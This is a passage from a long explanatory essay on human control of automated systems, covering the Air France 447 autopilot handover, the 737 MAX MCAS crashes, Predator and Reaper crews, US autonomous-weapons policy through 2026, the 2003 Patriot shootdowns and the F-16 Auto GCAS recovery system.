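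### Could the aircraft have handed over more gradually?

Mindell has argued that the aircraft could have handed over control more gradually. The BEA recorded that the autopilot's disconnection surprised the crew, but it did not reach Mindell's conclusion. In explaining the accident, it gave more weight to training, displays and how the pilots worked together.

The report's timings still help his argument. Before the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. An aircraft can measure its tilt without pitot tubes, so in principle the computers could have held the nose and thrust steady until the airspeed readings returned about a minute later. The pilots could have used that minute to read a message about the fault and find the procedure, which itself calls for a particular nose angle and thrust.

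However, nobody on board could have known that the fault would last only a minute. Engineers would have to decide how long the computers should keep flying on data they could not trust, and what they should do in heavy turbulence. If the computers handed over control too late, the pilots might take over an aircraft in a worse state. A clear message that the speeds were unreliable would have been a smaller change, and the BEA's findings support it more directly. It might not have been enough, since the co-pilots knew they had lost their speeds and still did not apply the procedure.

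Armstrong's handover was easier than the one on flight 447 in almost every way. He chose when to take over, had practised it many times, knew what the computer would continue to do for him and could see the ground. On flight 447 the computers handed over control automatically, when their information was at its worst, and then removed some of the protection that would have limited a pilot's mistake. The contrast supports Mindell's preference for adjustable automation. But it compares only one successful landing with one crash, and many airline crews have coped with an autopilot that disconnected unexpectedly.

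### Bainbridge's ironies and the experiments that followed

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the problem 26 years before the crash, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. The person has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both are difficult, because people lose concentration when very little happens and have had too little practice at the task. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the most spending on training.

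The pilot at the controls of flight 447 fits her description. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot normally does nearly all the flying between take-off and landing. An internal Air France safety review, which the BEA quoted, had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey later tested her argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) by combining the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the equipment worked and, less consistently, reduced people's workload. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions for people as well as helping them understand information.

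This analysis counted how often the differences were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. A system can also be safer overall while making some failures harder to handle. Aviation seems to be an example, since flying has become much safer as aircraft have become more automated. The loss of Flight 447 is therefore a reason to improve handovers rather than to remove autopilots.

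In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

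An earlier study by Casner, Geven and Williams, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), tested 18 pilots on emergencies that included a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it had been in training. When the same emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. Repeating a familiar exercise may therefore teach pilots to pass it without preparing them for unexpected emergencies.

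Many studies of automated cars measure how quickly drivers take back control. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency, and generally took longer if they had been reading. A system designed for the average driver would give the slowest drivers far too little time.

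The co-pilot of flight 447 announced that he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected. This was an excellent takeover by the usual measure, which is speed. But he had control of the aircraft long before he could have understood what was wrong with it. A test of a handover should therefore measure whether people know what state the machine is in, as well as how quickly they touch the controls.

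### The system that 737 MAX pilots had not heard of

A machine is even harder to understand when its manufacturer leaves part of it out of the manual. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle more like earlier 737s, but did not describe the software in the pilots' manual or train crews to expect it. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and it acted on readings from a single sensor.

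In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly. The pilots fought it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore overcome the fault, although Boeing had left them to work out how during an emergency.

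After the crash, Boeing told airlines about the problem and repeated the procedure for stopping it. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Its pilots also switched off the motor, but they were flying so fast that they struggled to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The second accident shows that telling pilots about a system is necessary but may not be enough. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once in each event and never to push the nose down harder than pilots could counteract by pulling back on the controls.

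### Where the blame falls

It is easy to blame a person who takes over a failing machine and crashes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology.

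One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters.

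Elish argues that something similar happened after flight 447. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the investigators' report, and mentioned the known problems with the pitot tubes further down. She contrasts this with a 1986 article about the Airbus A320, an earlier fly-by-wire aircraft, in which an expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". She also points out that Airbus pilots cannot feel each other's inputs through their own control sticks.

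Her best argument is about certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, even though people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. One person therefore remains responsible even though computers and their designers now have much of the control.

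The description "limited control" can be misleading here, because the aircraft followed the co-pilots' inputs throughout, and lowering the nose early enough would have saved it. The co-pilots did not accurately understand what was happening, partly because of their training and partly because of the cockpit. Elish accepts that they had enough information to respond. Her evidence about blame comes from a few news reports that she selected, which can illustrate the pattern but cannot show how common it is.

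On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the loss of Flight 447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots adequately. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

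AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reported that both companies planned to appeal, so the case may continue for years. The verdict shows that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, although the families had to wait 17 years. It also goes further than the evidence in the BEA's accident report, which included the pilots' actions among the causes. One can excuse people for a mistake without denying that they made it. Holding the companies solely responsible makes it harder to ask what another crew could do differently, just as calling the crash pilot error hides the decisions that companies and regulators made beforehand.

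### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers and European regulators have been considering whether a large passenger aircraft could fly with only one pilot at the controls for part of a journey. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency currently requires two pilots at their stations on every commercial jet, and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Under the most developed proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would work during the busy phases of a flight, but one could sleep during the cruise. A later step would be to have only one pilot on board.

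EASA managed a European research project that used workshops, surveys and flight simulators to see whether flights with one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as current flights with two. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate this with today's cockpits. EASA lists five areas of concern. An airline would need to know if the lone pilot had become incapacitated or drowsy, and the resting pilot might still be groggy after waking. Nobody would be there to check the lone pilot's actions, and toilet breaks would be difficult to arrange.

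Flight 447 shows that cruise is not automatically a safe time to remove a pilot from the cockpit. The captain had been gone for about ten minutes when the autopilot disconnected. He returned roughly 90 seconds later, but the aircraft was already in a deep stall. A pilot who had to wake up first could hardly have done better. But the flight crashed with two pilots at the controls. The second pilot gave useful advice but could not get his colleague to follow it, so an extra person helps only if the crew can work together under stress.

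Fatigue makes the proposal harder to defend. In October 2026 a European pilots' union published a survey of 7,200 pilots, in which 76.8 per cent said they had had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks (AVweb, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, 2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, and the union has an interest in the result. But even half that rate would matter much more in a cockpit with nobody else awake.

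In January 2025, EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It has since turned its attention to the "smart cockpit", which would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that pressure for smaller crews had not ended. The union has jobs to protect and airlines have money to save, which is a good reason to rely more on the research than on either party.

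None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns flying with one pilot. One would bring the warning systems of existing large aircraft closer to current standards, addressing a weakness that flight 447 exposed. The agency expected to finish a full revision of the plan in late 2026, for use from 2027. That year it also agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to speed up the introduction of automated cockpit equipment and to help pilots keep their skills. AFM's *Bilateral safety pledge targets simulator and training modernisation* describes this agreement as a statement of intent that changes no rules.

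On 28 September 2026, the US FAA announced that it would end exemptions allowing one pilot to fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these aircraft, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of a group of other single-pilot Citations. Since both groups had one pilot, the comparison does not measure the benefit of a second. The FAA had also found incomplete training records and falsified checks. Many operators did not meet the conditions of their exemptions, and a regulator that allowed airliners to cruise with one pilot would have to ensure that airlines met its conditions.

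Some small aircraft can now make an automatic emergency landing if the pilot collapses, and similar equipment might eventually resolve one of EASA's concerns. The agency wants to see any new technology's benefit demonstrated in normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. This would give airlines years of data on how often the equipment fails, while a second pilot is still there to deal with failures.

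## Military aircraft without a pilot on board

A pilot flew the MQ-1 Predator, usually from a ground station thousands of kilometres away. The US military first sent this slow, propeller-driven aircraft to film the Balkans in 1995. It later armed Predator with missiles, and retired it in 2018 in favour of the larger and faster MQ-9 Reaper. Mindell treats Predator as a prime example of a system that became less autonomous once it was deployed. He told MIT News that people had envisioned it as able to fly "without any human assistance", but that it ended up needing hundreds of people.

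The first part of that history is doubtful. When Predator first flew in 1994, its ground station already had a stick, a throttle and rudder pedals. The autopilot could follow a programmed route, but pilots took off and landed by hand, using a camera in the nose. If anyone had planned an aircraft with no pilot at all, they dropped the idea before Predator reached the field, so the military did not take autonomy away from a working aircraft. Its autonomy later grew. The Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative, took off and landed automatically, and the Air Force eventually gave the Reaper the same ability. Landing by hand had caused many Predator accidents, which supports the Defense Science Board's complaint that the armed forces were neglecting proven automation.

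The second part is better supported. In 2011 the Air Force said it needed 168 people for one Predator patrol. A patrol keeps one aircraft over its area day and night, with others flying out to relieve it. A Reaper patrol needed about 180 people. "Hundreds" is therefore a little high for a single patrol but fair for a unit that flies several.

These people were not all at work together. A post that someone must fill around the clock takes 168 hours a week (the match with the number of staff is a coincidence), or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. On that assumption about 40 people were on duty at any moment, and only two of them were flying the aircraft and aiming its camera. The rest were spread over several places:

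| Where | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| An airfield near the operation | Launch crew and mechanics | Take off and land by direct radio; repair, fuel and arm the aircraft |
| A ground station, often in Nevada | Pilot, sensor operator and intelligence coordinator | Fly the mission, aim the camera and laser, and pass on information |
| An intelligence centre | Analysts | Watch the video and report what it shows |
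| A headquarters, or with troops on the ground | Commanders, lawyers and air controllers | Assign the aircraft and decide on strikes |

The separate launch crew is needed because the satellite link delays control of the aircraft. A command travels about 72,000 kilometres, up to the satellite and down again, and the picture that shows its effect travels the same distance back. The round trip takes half a second, and processing raises the total delay to more than a second. That delay is tolerable at cruising height but dangerous a few metres above a runway.

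Predator crews did not feel detached, despite their distance from the aircraft. They might circle a single farmhouse for hours, watching the people who lived there. Mindell says that the operators suffer post-traumatic stress disorder at about the same rate as Air Force pilots who fly in their aircraft, although the operators are in no physical danger.

### Who approves a strike

A Predator or Reaper crew cannot normally decide on its own to fire. The approval chain depends on the rules for the operation, but the steps are usually similar. The crew and analysts first identify the target and look for civilians nearby. Staff estimate how much damage the weapon would do around the target, and a lawyer may advise on whether the strike is legal. A commander with the authority to approve strikes then decides. If troops on the ground need support, a trained controller with them gives the final clearance.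 The pilot releases the missile only after these steps, while the sensor operator holds a laser on the target to guide it.

The crew has one more chance to intervene after launch. If a civilian walks into view, the sensor operator can move the laser to steer the missile into empty ground, provided there are enough seconds left.

All these steps failed in Kabul on 29 August 2021. US forces followed a white car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and then destroyed it with a missile from a Reaper. The strike killed the driver, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes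 before the launch, although the child was easy to miss. People rather than a computer made the decision, and they had hours to think. More approvals would have helped only if an approver had looked for reasons to doubt the target.

### When the link fails

When a Reaper loses contact, it follows a route that its crew stores in advance and updates during the mission. Typically the aircraft climbs or holds its height, flies to a safe area and circles there until the link returns or it has to head home. It does not fire weapons. The stored route is a form of prior approval, like the abort conditions in an undersea vehicle.

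The stored route that an aircraft flies when it loses its radio link protects it only from the failure its planners had in mind. In April 2006 the US border agency was flying an unarmed version of the Reaper near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze. He moved to the neighbouring console, where a lever that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine's fuel. The lever was in the wrong position and cut the fuel off. The pilot saw the aircraft sinking but did not know why, so he deliberately broke the radio link to make it climb and fly its stored route. It could not climb without engine power, and it crashed. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had made a mistake by skipping the checklist for changing consoles, but the designers had also given one lever two unrelated functions.

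A stored route is useless if the aircraft doesn't follow it. In September 2009 a Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding and flew on towards the border. An American fighter fired on it before it could leave the country.

### A cargo helicopter that marines could read

Mindell said in a talk at Google that engineers had known for 20 years how to make an uncrewed aircraft take off, fly somewhere and land, but were only beginning to work out how it could do so at airports shared with other users and over populated areas. He encountered a military version of this problem while working on the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), the Navy's uncrewed cargo helicopter.

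The helicopter's size and speed frightened the marines who would receive the supplies. They also told the engineers that they were scared of any uncrewed aircraft in a combat zone when they did not know whose it was or what it was about to do. Even friendly aircraft scared them. A perfect landing algorithm would not have removed this fear, because someone standing beneath an approaching helicopter cannot see how good its algorithm is.

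The engineers responded by providing a few simple commands that a marine with brief training could give during the approach. For example, he could tell the helicopter to choose another landing zone. This would settle the most likely disagreement, in which the laser scanner had detected flat, clear ground that the marine knew was unsuitable.

To make the commands reliable, the engineers built the software around a state machine, a chart of the few states the helicopter could be in and the events that would move it from one to another. While the helicopter was choosing a landing zone, its computer had to turn millions of laser measurements into a map of slopes and obstacles, but the marine needed to know only that it was choosing a zone and what it would do if he told it to circle.

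The engineers then generated the marine's screen and the mission-management software from the same chart. The two shared one set of states, so a change to the helicopter's behaviour would carry over to the display. This is a stronger safeguard than adding a clear display at the end. Mindell said that no interface, however good, could make up for a system that behaved unpredictably.

In early 2014 two teams demonstrated competing designs at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Mindell says his team's trial went very well and its aircraft beat Lockheed Martin's. The winning company, Aurora Flight Sciences, later fitted the system to an old UH-1 "Huey" helicopter. In December 2017 marines at Quantico called the helicopter in with a tablet computer, and in May 2018 it delivered water, fuel and food during an exercise in the Californian desert. A safety pilot was on board for these later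 flights.

The trials showed that a person with very little training could use the system. Because they were demonstrations, they did not show how often a marine's command prevented a bad landing, or whether marines under fire would have had a minute to spare. A less ambitious machine, the uncrewed K-MAX helicopter, carried cargo in the war in Afghanistan. Two of them delivered about 2,000 tonnes for the marines from 2011 to 2014, flying planned routes while operators on the ground monitored them, and one crashed in 2013.

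AACUS supports Mindell's claim that engineers add interventions as a robot nears use in the field. Its engineers restricted how many ways the helicopter could behave towards the people below it, but they did not make it less capable, and it still chose its own landing zone.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Predictability matters even more when the aircraft carries a weapon. At Google, someone asked Mindell what would stop the military from putting a gun on such a helicopter and letting it fire at anything warm. He replied that official US policy ruled this out, since weapons were "always released under some kind of human approval process". He guessed that the policy would become stricter.

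The Washington research institute CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the US policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear in it. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually once it is on its way.

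The directive sorts weapons by what the person does:

| Category | The person's part | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets; the weapon may then guide itself | Action by consent |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon select and attack targets, and can stop it | Action by exception |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further intervention | Prior approval |

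Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon in the last category before it enters formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but a law passed for 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

Every weapon the directive covers must also pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they perform, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, but these rules would have ruled out the shared lever at Nogales if they had been applied to that console. The directive is the main US policy on autonomous weapons, yet it also does not cover mines, which are Mindell's example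 of such a weapon.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, provided that nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. That intention is hard for outsiders to check, and the same hardware may be able to work in either mode. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

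Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the review works. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon for months how it was carrying out the new version and got little information about reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days later, and called for a review every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum states that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy, but it also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct.

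A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would risk killing American troops, allies and civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, hoping the host country would then expel US forces.

The Senate's armed services committee has tried to write firmer rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. As of mid-November, Congress had not negotiated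 or passed a final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The armed forces are preparing to rely less on human input. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April. The guidance foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. It also says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the guidance describes the future and the response describes the present. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo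 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin work by October 2027.

Mindell's guess that the policy would become stricter therefore looks wrong so far, though Congress may still tighten it. Compliance with the existing guidelines is uneven. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

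### Combat aircraft that fly beside a crewed jet

The newest uncrewed combat aircraft fly themselves far more than Predator did. The US Air Force is developing jets to accompany its crewed fighters, and two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Anduril said that nobody steered its aircraft with a stick, even on the first flight. The computer followed a plan and managed the controls and throttle while a person supervised. The jets need this much autonomy because a fighter pilot could hardly fly a second aircraft by hand while flying their own.

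Computers can also fly violent manoeuvres. In 2023 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the software off, but did not have to during the dogfights.

People still make the decision to fire. In an Australian test in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, flew with a crewed fighter that found and tracked a target drone. An operator in a third aircraft, an E-7A radar plane, supervised the Ghost Bat. The Ghost Bat moved into position by itself, waited for authorisation from the E-7A, and then destroyed the target with a missile. On the ten-level scale, it was at about level 7 for flying and at level 5 for firing. US Air Force officials have also said that people will decide when their new jets use weapons.

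The way these aircraft are flown has changed since Predator in a way close to the linear progress that Mindell calls a myth. Decisions to fire fit his own account better, but the person's share in them may be shrinking less visibly. Software increasingly combines the sensor data and recommends a target before anyone approves it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right. This is a good argument because an operator who sees only what the software has selected may have little basis for refusing.

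### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crews of Patriot, a US air-defence system that uses radar and missiles, were in that position during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is ground-based, but the people it killed included three airmen on its own side.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have been heading for the battery itself. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

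The crew formally made the decision to fire, but the British inquiry found that they had almost nothing to judge by except the computer's classification. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Tornado's equipment for answering the battery's identification query had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew could not check with headquarters. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

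The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to one later account, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and a battery set to automatic then fired without a further command.

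Mistakes of this kind were likely because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the computer was 99.99 per cent reliable with aircraft would not have expected such a large share of false alarms.

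The Defense Science Board, which in 2012 criticised the armed forces for using too little autonomy, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had been operating too automatically. It recommended giving operators more control, and new software, displays and training to make that possible. The displays and training are essential because more control alone would not have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado to identify it.

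Refusing to fire would also have been frightening, because a crew that hesitated could have died if the alarm had been real. Joichi Ito said at the National Academy of Engineering forum, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." An operator in this position can easily be blamed for a decision the designers had largely made already.

Under the 2023 directive, a supervised system that defends a base against missiles would probably not need the senior review. There are good reasons for the exemption, as such weapons are old, familiar and necessary. But the events of 2003 show that defensive systems are not safe merely because their intended targets are objects, since aircraft are also objects and can have people inside.

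### Speed, jamming and responsibility

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of their concerns is whether a machine can apply the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. This weighing depends on the circumstances, and a rule written months earlier may not fit them.

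Another concern is who answers for a mistake. The directive makes the people who authorise or operate a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the law. Operators who choose the target can explain their choice, but those who only switch the weapon on may not know what it will hit, and a court might struggle to show that they intended or could have foreseen the result. America's allies share this concern but word their policies differently. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" while NATO asks for "clear human responsibility". Responsibility is easier to assign on paper than oversight, but it does little good if the responsible person could not have prevented the mistake.

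Speed is the best argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but it applies mainly to defence. When several missiles approach a ship together, its crew may have only seconds to respond to each, and a person who can only agree with the computer delays the response without improving the decision. Attacks on ground targets are seldom so hurried. The Kabul strike team felt great pressure to act because a bomb had killed 13 service members three days earlier, but letting a computer fire sooner would not have made anyone safer.

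The US government also argues that automated targeting could spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. That is plausible when someone has correctly identified the target and the computer guides the weapon to it. Accuracy did not protect the family in Kabul, because the target had been misidentified.

Jamming raises a different problem, because an aircraft that has lost its link cannot receive approval from its operator. Both sides in Ukraine have found ways to keep a person involved in flying small attack drones despite jamming. In one, the operator marks a target on the video and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. In another, the drone unreels a hair-thin optical fibre as it flies, which carries live video and is unaffected by radio jamming. Like the undersea robot Jason, this kind of drone gives up freedom of movement for a good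 connection.

Neither method suits an aircraft that must search for targets hundreds of kilometres inside hostile territory. The practical choice there is between prior approval and not attacking, and much depends on how old the approval is when the weapon strikes. The scene hardly changes in ten seconds, but after an hour the lorries a commander expected may have left and a bus may have parked in their place. The 2023 directive deals with this by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request new approval from an operator. A weapon whose communications are jammed can't contact an operator, so under the current rules it has to stop.

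## Safety systems that act without asking a person

Engineers have built systems that act without waiting for a person's decision when an aircraft is diving at the ground, when a pilot has passed out, or when a rocket is heading for a town. A weapon that loses contact can usually give up its attack without endangering anyone, but there is no such harmless option in these emergencies. All three systems rely on prior approval, because people decided beforehand what each should do and when.

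### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a hard turn that pressed him into his seat with more than eight times the force of gravity and drained the blood from his brain. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

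Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery at that moment, rolling its wings level and climbing at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with the ground ahead, using an onboard terrain map and adding a safety buffer. The software takes over only when the path touches the ground profile, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

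The system can wait longer before acting if it predicts the recovery as well as the current path. A pilot diving to attack a target is always on a path that ends in the ground, so a system that reacted to that path alone would interfere constantly. Hobbs and colleagues explain the principle with a car heading for a wall. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* is how hard it can brake. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, that is 900 ÷ 16, or about 56 metres. The system doesn't need to take over from the driver when the wall is 60 metres away, but at 50 metres it is too late to prevent a crash.

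To decide how late Auto GCAS could acceptably act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still missed the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system is unlikely to interrupt anyone who has the dive under control.

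In the Arizona dive, the system could not have waited for an answer. The aircraft was losing about 900 feet per second when the recovery began, and it had about 2,900 feet to spare at its lowest point. If the same recovery had started 2,900 ÷ 900 = 3.2 seconds later, the aircraft would have hit the ground. The instructor's calls had already taken about four seconds, and some of the awake drivers whom Eriksson and Stanton tested took far longer than that to take back control of a car. The margin would have been even smaller if the student had not woken up and pulled harder than the system would have done alone. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student recalled being confused for a second before he saw the ground.

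### Why preventing a crash comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system must not put the aircraft out of control, and it must stay off if equipment it depends on has failed, because a navigation fault might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To avoid interfering, it must not hinder landings, low-level flying or combat manoeuvres. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one, choose a smaller safety buffer or switch the system off.

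This order makes sense because pilots have to be willing to leave the system on. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single false "fly-up" to make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that Auto GCAS had carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the end of flight testing in 2010.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version for light aircraft in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*. It prevented a collision in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when they checked it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, it would have taken over needlessly on more than 30 per cent of the flights, especially near airports.

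That is at least 2,400 flights with a false alarm. US light aircraft have about one fatal accident of any kind per 100,000 hours, or about 0.03 per 3,000 hours. Hardly any pilots would put up with so many interruptions for such a rare benefit. The problem may be solvable, since *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few needless activations with a related system, though in only 61 hours of testing.

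### Two decades of delay, and 11 or 12 aircraft saved

Auto GCAS was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force did not put it into regular service until 2014. Shapiro writes that the programme stopped because of accident data that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, later found unusable. The data left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. When Mapes added the hours in his 2003 review, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

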